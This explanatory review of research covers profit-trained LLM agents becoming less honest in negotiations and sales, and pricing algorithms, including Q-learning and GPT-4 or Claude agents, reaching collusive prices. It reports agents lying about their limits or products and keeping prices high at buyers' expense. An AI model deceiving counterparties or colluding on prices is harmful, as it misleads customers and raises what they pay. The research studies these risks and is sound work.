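Training also made the agents less honest. GPT-5.2 was given both agents' limits and rated how honest the better-informed agent had been about its own limit in each conversation. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading statements that were technically true, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant full openness even at a disadvantage to the agent. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored about 2. Training lowered the buyer's score by about 0.35. It lowered the seller's score by 0.44 with GRPO and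 by 0.72 with CISPO. The untrained buyer became more trusting when it faced the GRPO-trained seller.

The scores are uncertain. One of the researchers rated twenty conversations without seeing GPT-5.2's scores and gave the same score only 27% of the time, usually judging the agents more harshly. But GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also rated every conversation and ranked the sixteen experiments by honesty in almost the same order as GPT-5.2 had. The fall in honesty also appeared when the trained models bargained over goods costing up to $10,000, although they had trained only on items costing up to $10.

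Models can score low on honesty without profit training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five models that had no bargaining training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When these models knew more than the other side, they scored between 1.0 and 1.3, about the same as the CISPO-trained seller. The test conditions differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough. Still, the training seems to have lowered a fairly candid small model's honesty to a level that other models reach with an ordinary prompt.

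The harder bargaining also destroyed value. The GRPO-trained seller's deal rate was 13 percentage points lower than the untrained seller's, and the CISPO-trained seller's was 28 points lower. A failed deal produces no surplus, so welfare fell by 13% and 28% of the available surplus, respectively.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model to play both buyer and seller against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour even though both sides were trained, and fewer deals closed. In one setting, where the seller did not know the buyer's limit, total welfare fell from 90% of the available surplus to 83%. The main text reports a loss of up to 14% from this self-play, but in the detailed results that figure is for the trained model selling to an untrained buyer. The largest loss they single out with the trained model on both sides is 8%.

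### Whether the talk made the money

When a trained agent lies more and earns more, the lying may not be the cause of the higher earnings. To investigate this, Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the trained models without messages, so the agents could exchange only prices.

They report that removing messages eliminated the CISPO-trained buyer's price advantage. Its deals closed below the midpoint between the two limits by 0.22 of the surplus with messages and by 0.01 without them. But untrained models that bargained without messages settled 0.21 above the midpoint, so the trained buyer still did better than they did by about 0.22, roughly half of its advantage with messages. These comparisons are approximate because the runs may have differed slightly in their sampling settings.

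The GRPO-trained buyer got the same price with or without messages, about 0.15 below the midpoint, although its honesty had fallen just as much. Its misleading messages apparently did not get it a better price in the situation it had trained for. This can happen because the reward arrives once, at the end of the conversation, and training reinforces everything in a profitable attempt. If a misleading message happens to accompany a low bid, both become more likely, even if only the bid improved the price.

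Without messages, the CISPO-trained seller still got high prices, but the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76% to 30%, or from 63% to 2.5% when it did not know the buyer's limit. The messages seem to have kept buyers negotiating despite extreme demands. Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't train any model without messages, and a seller trained that way might learn a better way to close deals.

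Among the five models without bargaining training, sellers did not benefit from private information. When the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only a range, the buyer's share of the surplus exceeded the seller's by 17 to 41 points, although theory predicts that the seller will take most of it. The informed sellers often misled buyers but then made generous concessions. The uninformed buyers opened with bids below the seller's true limit about two thirds of the time, which helped them more than misleading messages helped the sellers. They raised their bids afterward, but in most of the models they still ended with better final offers than buyers who knew the seller's limit.

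### Profit from better matching

In a negotiation over one item, the agent has few honest ways to earn more. It can close more deals or hold out for a better price. The seller in Liu and colleagues' study had more options because it had several products and several buyers. Each buyer could take only one product, and the limit on total messages was too low for the seller to negotiate at length with everyone.

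In this market, an early sale can be a mistake even if it makes a profit. Suppose a buyer accepts a basic lamp for $5 above cost but would have paid $15 above cost for a better one. After the sale, the buyer and the basic lamp leave the market, so the seller loses the more profitable match. The trained seller learned to offer prices across several products, use the responses to estimate what each buyer valued, and choose which buyers to send its remaining messages to. It equalled or beat much larger general-purpose models at capturing surplus and matching products to buyers.

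The rules of the simulation also made some lies less useful. Each buyer started with a fixed private value for every product, and the seller's claims about the product could not change it. A false claim about silicone, for example, could not make a watch case worth more to the buyer. The seller could still bluff about its costs or about interest from other buyers. Fixed values also don't fully protect buyers, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues' buyers had fixed limits too and sometimes paid more than those limits.

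Liu and colleagues measured profit, matching and rule-breaking, but not honesty, so their trained seller may have misled buyers while learning to match them. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to trade with one partner when neither side knew the other's limit. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, that study measured only payoffs. The two studies show that profit training can improve a bargainer's skill, but not whether the bargainer stays honest.

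### When training did not increase lying

It is also hard to decide what counts as a lie. El and Zou's model may have been guessing when it wrote that a watch case was silicone. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a test that separates lies from mistakes using customer-service cases in which written rules determine what the customer is owed. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their credit card, but the shop would rather give store credit.

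Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the customer is owed. They count later false statements as lies only if the model answered correctly. The model then reads a private note about the company's interests, such as the pressure to avoid cash refunds, and speaks with a simulated customer. The note doesn't tell it to lie. Across 18 models, the average rate of lying under this pressure was about 25%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half the cases. Without the pressure, the rate was at most 2.1% for the 16 models with published results.

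These differences come from prompts, but the researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the outcomes of its conversations. When they fine-tuned it on conversations that ended as the company wanted, its rate of lying under pressure went from 51% to 52%, with a 95% interval for the change of −8 to +9 points. The rate was 50% after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse conversations. After fifty steps of GRPO it was 53%, also too small a change to distinguish from chance. For a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, the rate went from 21% to between 23% and 25%, with even wider intervals.

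The training was probably too weak to show whether rewarding a company's preferred outcome teaches a model to lie, so this result is weaker evidence against that idea than it first appears. Even rewarding the lies themselves did not clearly increase lying. When the researchers trained Llama on conversations in which GPT-5.1 had detected a lie, its rate of lying rose from 47% to 52% and 55%, and neither increase was statistically clear.

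One reason is a shortage of successful examples. The untrained model reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of its conversations and the outcome the customer was owed in 49%. Training toward the customer's outcome therefore gave the model far more successes to learn from, and it did reduce lying, from 51% to 40%.

Training on the selected conversations also made lies more likely to succeed. In conversations without commercial pressure, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 77% after training on conversations with lies, and to 76% after training on conversations without them. Because the rise was nearly the same in both cases, practice at this kind of conversation is a more likely cause than the reward for lying.

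*Evolving Deception* reports a stronger drift among agents that revise their own instructions. Two service providers bid for a client's work, and the client chooses between them based only on their public statements. Each provider has a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o compares this profile with what the provider told the client. After a session, an agent reflects on what happened and revises its instructions once.

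When an agent could submit only one proposal, it made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model, even though the prompt did not mention deception. The revision can therefore hardly have introduced the habit. In a version that permitted deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after it revised its instructions, and it also made more false claims. But permission without revision led every model to put more deception into its bids and raised no model's win rate by more than four points, so more lying did little by itself. The revised bids may have won because their lies were more coherent or because they answered the client's needs better, and the rise in false claims doesn't show which.

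### What makes lying pay

Suppose a false claim earns an agent an extra g if the buyer believes it and costs L if the buyer catches it. If the buyer catches it with probability d, lying raises the average reward when

(1 − d)g > dL, or L/g < (1 − d)/d.

This threshold is like the refund rate in the earlier seller example. In El and Zou's simulation, customers could not check claims, so d was close to zero and any gain from a false claim made it worthwhile.

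KnownLieBench gives an idea of how much d can vary. Some of its simulated customers started with high trust in the agent and others with low trust. All could look up the company's policy, but the trusting ones did so less often, so the option protected them less. Among the 11 models that lied most, wary customers caught about 72% of lies and trusting ones about 32%. By the formula, lying to wary customers is worthwhile only if the loss from being caught is less than about 0.4 times the gain, while lying to trusting customers is worthwhile even if the loss is twice the gain.

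The models in that test lied about equally often to both groups. They had not been trained on the results, so they had not learned to treat the groups differently. Training a model on profit from both kinds of customer would reward it for working out who was likely to check and lying only to the rest.

Being caught lying also had few consequences in most of these simulations. El and Zou's customers could not return a product or warn others, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents started each negotiation with no memory of previous ones. A caught liar could lose that deal, but the reward did not count any other consequence.

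The gain g depends on whether a claim can change the buyer's decision. A claim can do this when the buyer has to trust the seller's knowledge, as in the watch case or when a service provider describes its abilities. Claims matter less when buyers already know what each product is worth to them, as in Liu and colleagues' market, which also offered large gains from honest matching. In a one-item negotiation, most of the available improvement comes from moving the price, and one obvious way to try to move it is to mislead the other side about one's limit.

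Lying can spread even when g is close to zero. Training discourages a behaviour only if it lowers the reward, so a false claim that does not lower the reward can spread by appearing alongside something that raises it, such as a low bid or a lively style. This would explain why false claims increased in Qwen's sales pitches with almost no gain in sales, and why the GRPO-trained buyer became less honest although its messages did not improve its prices. Making lies unprofitable may therefore not be enough to remove them, because they have to lower the reward often enough to affect training.

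None of these experiments trained the same model in two markets that differed only in whether buyers could check claims. El and Zou suggest that real customers might penalise invented details because they know things from outside the pitch. A simple test would be to let half of the customers in their task read the product description before choosing, and keep the training otherwise the same. If the rate of false claims made to those customers still rose, customers' inability to check would not be the main cause of the increase.

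## Trial-and-error pricing algorithms and high prices

The sellers in those simulations profited from what their customers or trading partners did not know. Sellers can also profit at the expense of fully informed buyers if all the sellers keep their prices high. A cartel does this by agreement, which competition law forbids. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price above the competitive level without any agreement, because it expects its rivals to react if it cuts.

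Economists have generally thought that tacit collusion is very hard for people to achieve. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues asked whether pricing software trained on profit could learn it by trial and error. Their simulated market has become a standard test for pricing algorithms.

### Two sellers in the standard market

In each period, two sellers choose their prices at the same time, buyers respond, and each seller sees what the other charged. The next period then starts with the same demand. A unit costs 1 to supply and both products have quality 2. The share of potential buyers who choose the first seller is

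q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

This is called logit demand. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures differentiation, or how much buyers' tastes differ between the products. If it were smaller, more buyers would switch for a small price difference.

The first seller's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. The competitive price is about 1.47, where each seller earns 0.223 and neither could earn more by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each. Calvano and colleagues measured how far a pair of sellers had moved from the first outcome towards the second by the profit gain,

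Δ = (average profit − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223).

An average profit of 0.314 therefore gives a profit gain of 0.091/0.114, or 80%. Two sellers each earn that profit when both charge about 1.74. The usual measure of consumer surplus for logit demand gives the resulting loss to buyers.

| Outcome | Price | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.715 | 1.161 |
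| Profit gain of 80% | 1.74 | 0.314 | 0.474 | 1.103 |
| Joint monopoly | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.327 | 1.002 |

When both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.74, the sellers together gain 0.18 and buyers lose 0.24. The difference of 0.06 is welfare lost on sales that no longer happen.

At 1.74, each seller could earn more for one period by undercutting the other. The most profitable cut, to about 1.59, would raise its profit from 0.314 to 0.339. But if the rival responded and both charged 1.47 in the next period, the seller would earn 0.091 less than at 1.74, a loss almost four times its gain. A single price cut is therefore unprofitable for a seller that expects a short price war to follow.

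### How Q-learning chooses a price

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every combination of a state s and a price a. In the main experiment, the state is the two sellers' prices from the previous period. Each seller can choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging a in state s and then choosing the best prices afterward.

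In most periods, the algorithm looks up the row for the current state and charges the price with the highest entry. It receives a profit π, observes the new state s′ and updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest entry in the row for s′].

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. Suppose the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest entry in the new row is 5.20. The bracketed term is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24 = 5.036. Because the bracketed term includes the value of the next state, a price that tends to start a price war eventually gets a low entry, even if it earns a high profit at first.

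The algorithm also has to try prices that look worse, or it would never correct a wrong entry. It therefore charges a random price with a probability that starts at 100% and gradually falls. In the main experiment, the probability was still 67% after 100,000 periods but below 2% after a million.

Each algorithm's reward is its own seller's profit, and neither is instructed to cooperate. Q-learning reliably finds the best policy when a single algorithm faces a stable environment and explores enough. This is not guaranteed when two algorithms learn while competing with each other, because each one's environment changes as the other learns.

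### What happened after a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran the main experiment 1,000 times, and the average profit gain was 85%. The average gain stayed between 70% and 90% when they varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration over a wide range. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone do not establish collusion, since the algorithms might have missed a more profitable price. So Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions necessary for collusion. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot react to a price cut, made only small profit gains. When the researchers reduced the discount factor to 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding, because the competitive price was not one of the 15 available prices. The gain rose slightly again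 at even lower discount factors, which the theory of collusion does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspected that lowering the discount factor had also disrupted the learning.

In their best-known test, they waited until learning had finished, forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both continue as they had learned. Where both prices had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the following period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutting seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

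After a small forced cut, both algorithms charged even less than the forced price before prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues argued that punishment would produce this pattern, but prices merely drifting back to a resting point would not. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts and then resume cooperation. A firm would have little reason to replace such an algorithm, because the firm could not easily earn more by charging less.

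### A punishment or a path back

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms and found the same reaction and high prices again. On average, prices were 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 86% if both sellers charge the average price.

They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for a period. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, even though punishing undercutting gives it no obvious reason to respond this way to a price increase. Prices then returned to their old level, as they did after a forced cut.

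This is because, once learning stops, the tables lead from each pair of prices to exactly one next pair. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, all 225 possible price pairs eventually led to the same prices or the same repeating cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Even with tables filled with random numbers, prices returned to their starting point 70% of the time, although this took about 14 periods instead of five. Calvano and colleagues had noticed in their own data that prices almost always came back from any starting point, but they took it as a sign that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation.

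A rival that reacts to every price change can still deter a seller from undercutting, so what matters is whether undercutting is profitable, not the direction of the reaction. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the best long-term plan for each algorithm against its partner's fixed table. These plans earned 17.5% more on average than the algorithms' learned behaviour. In five pairs that they trained until behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the improvement was 10.4%.

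This seems to conflict with the original study, which reported that in about half of its runs each algorithm responded optimally to the other along the usual path of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered one changed price at a time. A seller may lose by undercutting once and then returning to its old behaviour, but gain by undercutting and then following a different plan.

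Their calculation is a serious problem for the claim that punishment holds these prices up. It is weaker evidence of how long the prices would last in a real market, because to find the better plan they needed the rival's complete table and had to assume it would never change. A competing firm couldn't see that table or count on it staying the same.

Two further tests suggest that the algorithms had adapted to their particular partners instead of learning a general strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each algorithm with a scripted seller that kept its price high until the algorithm undercut it, and then charged the competitive price from then on. 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four periods. When the researchers swapped partners between trained pairs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had also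 swapped partners, but let the algorithms keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### Collusion by mistake

If the algorithms could earn more by undercutting, they must have failed to learn this. One reason is that Q-learning corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates. If the algorithm's estimate of a price's value is too high, it charges that price, earns less than expected and lowers the estimate. If the estimate is too low, it avoids the price and gets no new information about it. Once random exploration has faded, the algorithm can therefore undervalue a price cut permanently.

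In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration of this kind, rather than great sophistication, could explain what looks like collusion. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) offers evidence that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishment to algorithms that experiment at the same time and are slow to revise what they have learned. It reports high prices even among algorithms that have no memory and ignore the future, so threats are useless among them.

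Calvano and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In a later paper, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they observe that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design, and they try to separate genuine collusion from the spurious kind.

A lack of exploration cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the original experiments, profit gains tended to be largest when exploration was extensive and the learning rate was low, and fell only when either setting became extreme. More exploration also made the algorithms more likely to respond optimally to each other, by Calvano and colleagues' measure. The timing of exploration may matter more than its total amount. An algorithm that explores for a long time does so mostly against a rival that is also charging random prices. By the time the rival's prices settle, the algorithm has almost stopped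 testing whether undercutting is profitable.

### High prices without threats

Firms can also end up with high prices using much simpler methods. A seller might estimate demand from its own past prices and sales, ignore its rivals and charge whatever price the estimate favours. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers of this kind. In one of their examples, supplying the product costs nothing and

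sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price, plus random noise.

The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is 2.08. If the rival's price moves independently, a seller that ignores it will still correctly estimate that raising its own price by 1 loses 1 unit of sales. Two such sellers end up at 1.56. But if the two prices happen to rise and fall together, the seller's sales fall by only 0.6 when it charges 1 more, because its rival also charges 1 more. The seller concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are, and charges 2.5/(2 × 0.6) = 2.08, the joint monopoly price. If the rival's price moves by only half as much as the seller's, the seller charges 1.79.

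The high price comes from a statistical error that happens to benefit both sellers. Neither seller is threatening the other or looking at the other's price.

Wu and Zeevi found that such errors persist when sellers gradually stop experimenting. Prices then settled at many different levels depending on chance. Most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, but prices settled close to the competitive level when one seller experimented much more than the other. A seller that experiments more gets better estimates, which gives its rivals a reason to experiment more. Wu and Zeevi proved that sellers that never stop experimenting reach competitive prices under certain conditions, and in their simulations these sellers reached competitive prices even when those conditions didn't hold.

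Wu and Zeevi also showed that a seller does better by including its rivals' prices in its estimates. If sellers switch to this method for their own benefit, prices become competitive, so Wu and Zeevi regard the high prices as failures to learn that a market would tend to correct. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) is less reassuring. It found that sellers can settle on high prices if they set random prices for an initial period, estimate demand without considering rivals and then stop experimenting. The two results are consistent, because continued experimentation corrects the error in Wu and Zeevi's model. Wu and Zeevi also assumed that sellers experiment independently, which might not be true of sellers that buy software from the same vendor.

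These sellers all make mistakes, but Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay high even when both sellers choose sensibly. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second commits to drawing its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to what the first does.

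Suppose two sellers compete for buyers who will pay up to 1, production is free, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Competition would normally push the price close to zero. But suppose the second seller randomly charges 1 half the time and 0.40 the other half. If the first seller charges just under 0.40, it always wins and earns almost 0.40. If it charges just under 1, it wins half the time and earns almost 0.50 on average, so it learns to charge just under 1. The second seller then makes a sale whenever it charges 0.40 and earns 0.20 on average. Buyers pay about 0.70 on average.

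Both sellers earn far more than they would under competition, without either threatening the other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved a similar result for any no-regret algorithm, if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices at random. They suggested widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include such cases.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replied that collusion requires at least two participants. In his view, the first seller is only doing what any good pricing algorithm would do facing stable demand, and the second is manipulating the market on its own. He would call the outcome non-competitive instead of collusive, but he agrees that ensuring competitive prices would require regulating sellers like the second one. The distinction affects who is to blame and what the law can do, but not the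 price buyers pay.

### Years of practice

Q-learning needs a very large number of price changes. At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour, and eight years for one that changed them every five minutes. Prices start to rise long before learning is complete, but *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) still describes Q-learning as too slow to learn in real time in an actual market.

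A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the swapped-partner tests suggest that this would help only a little with collusion. An algorithm that has learned to keep prices high with one partner mostly loses that ability with another. Faster methods may reduce the training time needed. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), neural networks replace the table used in Q-learning. They can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices, and in some runs they reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learning did. Language models can set prices without any training in the market.

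### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations have to report their prices to a public database, so the software can track every rival's prices and researchers can study every price change. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to examine what happened when stations adopted the software.

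No public record shows which stations adopted pricing algorithms, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. According to a summary by two of them, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), they looked at how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

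Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To deal with this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations, regardless of conditions at each one.

Adopting pricing algorithms raised fuel stations' margins by an estimated 15% or so on average. A margin is the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 15% higher margin adds just over one cent.

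Stations with no nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software, though they should have benefited too if it had worked by predicting demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, to almost 40% above those in markets where none had. The size of the increases is uncertain, since Assad and colleagues' September 2020 draft put the average increase at 9% and the increase in two-station markets where both adopted at 28%. But the drafts and the published paper agree on where margins rose.

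Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. Its response to price increases did not change. The petrol stations therefore behaved more like sellers punishing undercutting than the Q-learning algorithms did, because those algorithms also cut prices after increases. But a simple rule to match any lower price nearby would produce the same pattern without any training.

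According to econlife's *algorithmic gasoline prices* (2020), a blog post about an early draft, the researchers suspected that the software had taken about a year to learn to keep prices high. A station that changed its price every hour would go through fewer than 9,000 periods in a year, around 1% of what Q-learning typically needed. If the software did spend that year learning, it must have learned much faster than Q-learning or started with knowledge from past data. Managers could also have spent the year adjusting its settings.

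The study is good evidence that widespread adoption weakened competition. It can't show whether the software learned to do this on its own, because the researchers did not see the code. They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor, which might have coordinated their prices through shared data. The estimates could also be biased if a brand adopted new software as part of a wider plan to raise margins.

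### Fast followers and Project Nessie

Prices can rise simply because one seller can change its price faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected prices for allergy medicines from large online retailers. Some retailers could change their prices within hours, while others changed them only once a day or once a week. The faster retailers charged less for the same products.

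Calvano and colleagues' market can illustrate why this may still be bad for buyers. Suppose one seller sets its price for the week, and the other always responds immediately with its own most profitable price. If the slow seller cuts its price, the fast one cuts too, so the slow seller gains few customers. It does better to charge about 1.64. The fast seller then charges about 1.55, below its rival's price but above the competitive price of 1.47. The slow seller earns 0.237 and the fast one 0.295, compared with 0.223 each under competition. Together, their profit gain is 38%, without any learning or agreement.

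The fast seller responds with whatever price earns it the most at that moment, not to punish anyone. The slow seller gains less, but it still prefers this to both sellers setting prices at the same speed. Brown and MacKay concluded from their own model that simple algorithms that respond to rivals can raise prices even when firms compete.

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued Amazon, alleging among other things that it had profited from its rivals' automatic pricing responses. They said an algorithm known inside Amazon as Project Nessie identified products for which other online shops would follow a price increase. Amazon allegedly raised those prices and kept them there if the others followed. The regulators claim this brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit. Amazon says the project was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices down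 to unsustainable levels, and that it abandoned the project years ago because it did not work as intended.

In 2024, the judge allowed the federal claims to proceed, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027, so the account of Nessie remains an allegation. Even if accurate, it describes a company deliberately looking for rivals that would follow its prices, not an algorithm discovering tacit collusion through trial and error.

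## Language models as pricing agents

A firm can automate pricing without years of trial and error by telling a general-purpose language model to set prices that maximise long-run profit. The model can start at once, using whatever it learned about pricing from textbooks, news and court cases. The experiments described here did not use profit to train the language models, so any high prices the models reached are not evidence of what agents learn when profit is the training signal.

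In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. In each of 300 periods, each copy received its unit cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' recent prices, and its own sales and profits. It did not receive the demand formula, and its instructions did not mention that the rival was software. Before choosing a price, it wrote notes containing a plan and a list of insights, which were included in its prompt for the next period. In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them between periods.

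### Small changes of wording

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to try different strategies. One added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales.

Each version ran 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the reminder about undercutting, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain was 55%, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the joint monopoly profit. With the warning about profitability, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits were close to the monopoly maximum.

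The reminder gave GPT-4 no new information. Given the prompt without the reminder and asked whether undercutting typically sells more, GPT-4 answered yes 20 times out of 20. The wording changed what GPT-4 focused on. A similar change had a large effect in an auction where the item was worth the same to both bidders. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, while those told that higher bids win more often each earned 0.6%.

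Fish and colleagues also told the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should make undercutting more attractive, but the average price stayed at 1.69. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the warning about profitability. The average price was 1.79, but the profit gain was only 43%. It would have been 89% if both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, so some sellers must have undercut each other or charged more than the monopoly price.

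### What the plans said about price wars

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's plans mentioned a price war, and almost all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's insights each time, but that alone can't explain why prices rose with one kind of sentence and fell with the other.

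The written plans therefore influence prices. Each price shift is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but small shifts could add up over many periods.

It is less clear that the agents punished undercutting. After a rival cut its price by ten cents, an agent given the warning about profitability lowered its own by about one cent in the next period, and by about two cents in total if the rival kept the lower price. This response is too small to deter undercutting. Under the market's demand formula, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.74 to 1.59 against such a rival would raise its profit from 0.314 to about 0.326. The agents may have reacted more strongly to large cuts than this average suggests, but prices seem to have stayed high mainly because the agents did not test whether a cut would raise profit.

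### Markets with different models

Real competitors may buy their software from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets of four sellers, using the cheapest current model from each of four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available and used a shortened version of the instructions with no reminder about undercutting. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes. Lee tested 11 market compositions: four used a single model, six split the sellers evenly between two models, and one used all four models. Each composition ran 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

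| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Consumer surplus | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0% | 1.02 | – |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 100% | 0.36 | – |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 0.50 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | 0.24 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 0.86 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | 0.29 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 0.35 | 20 |
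| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 0.57 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 0.46 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 0.81 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 0.92 | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.55 | −11% | 0.96 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 2% | 0.98 | 5 |

The GPT-only market shows why low profits don't imply competition. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left. Buyers and sellers together got about 0.55, less than half of the 1.16 they would get under a monopoly. No one gained from these prices, so it would be hard to call them collusion.

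Gemini and Claude reached high prices in a simpler way than the theory of tacit collusion suggests. Prices stayed high because the agents started high and rarely tried profitable cuts, much as the Q-learning algorithms failed to discover them. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods and then almost stopped moving. In four of the Gemini-only runs, prices never left 3.00. Each seller there earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. After period 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. With three rivals at the monopoly price, a seller could have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50.

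Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini seemed to raise prices, because its high opening price caused market prices to stop falling at a higher level. Only the market with all four models was clearly more competitive than its single-model counterparts, and that result remained statistically significant on just one of Lee's two tests after correction for multiple comparisons. Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (2026) also found little difference between same-company and cross-company pairs, in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices.

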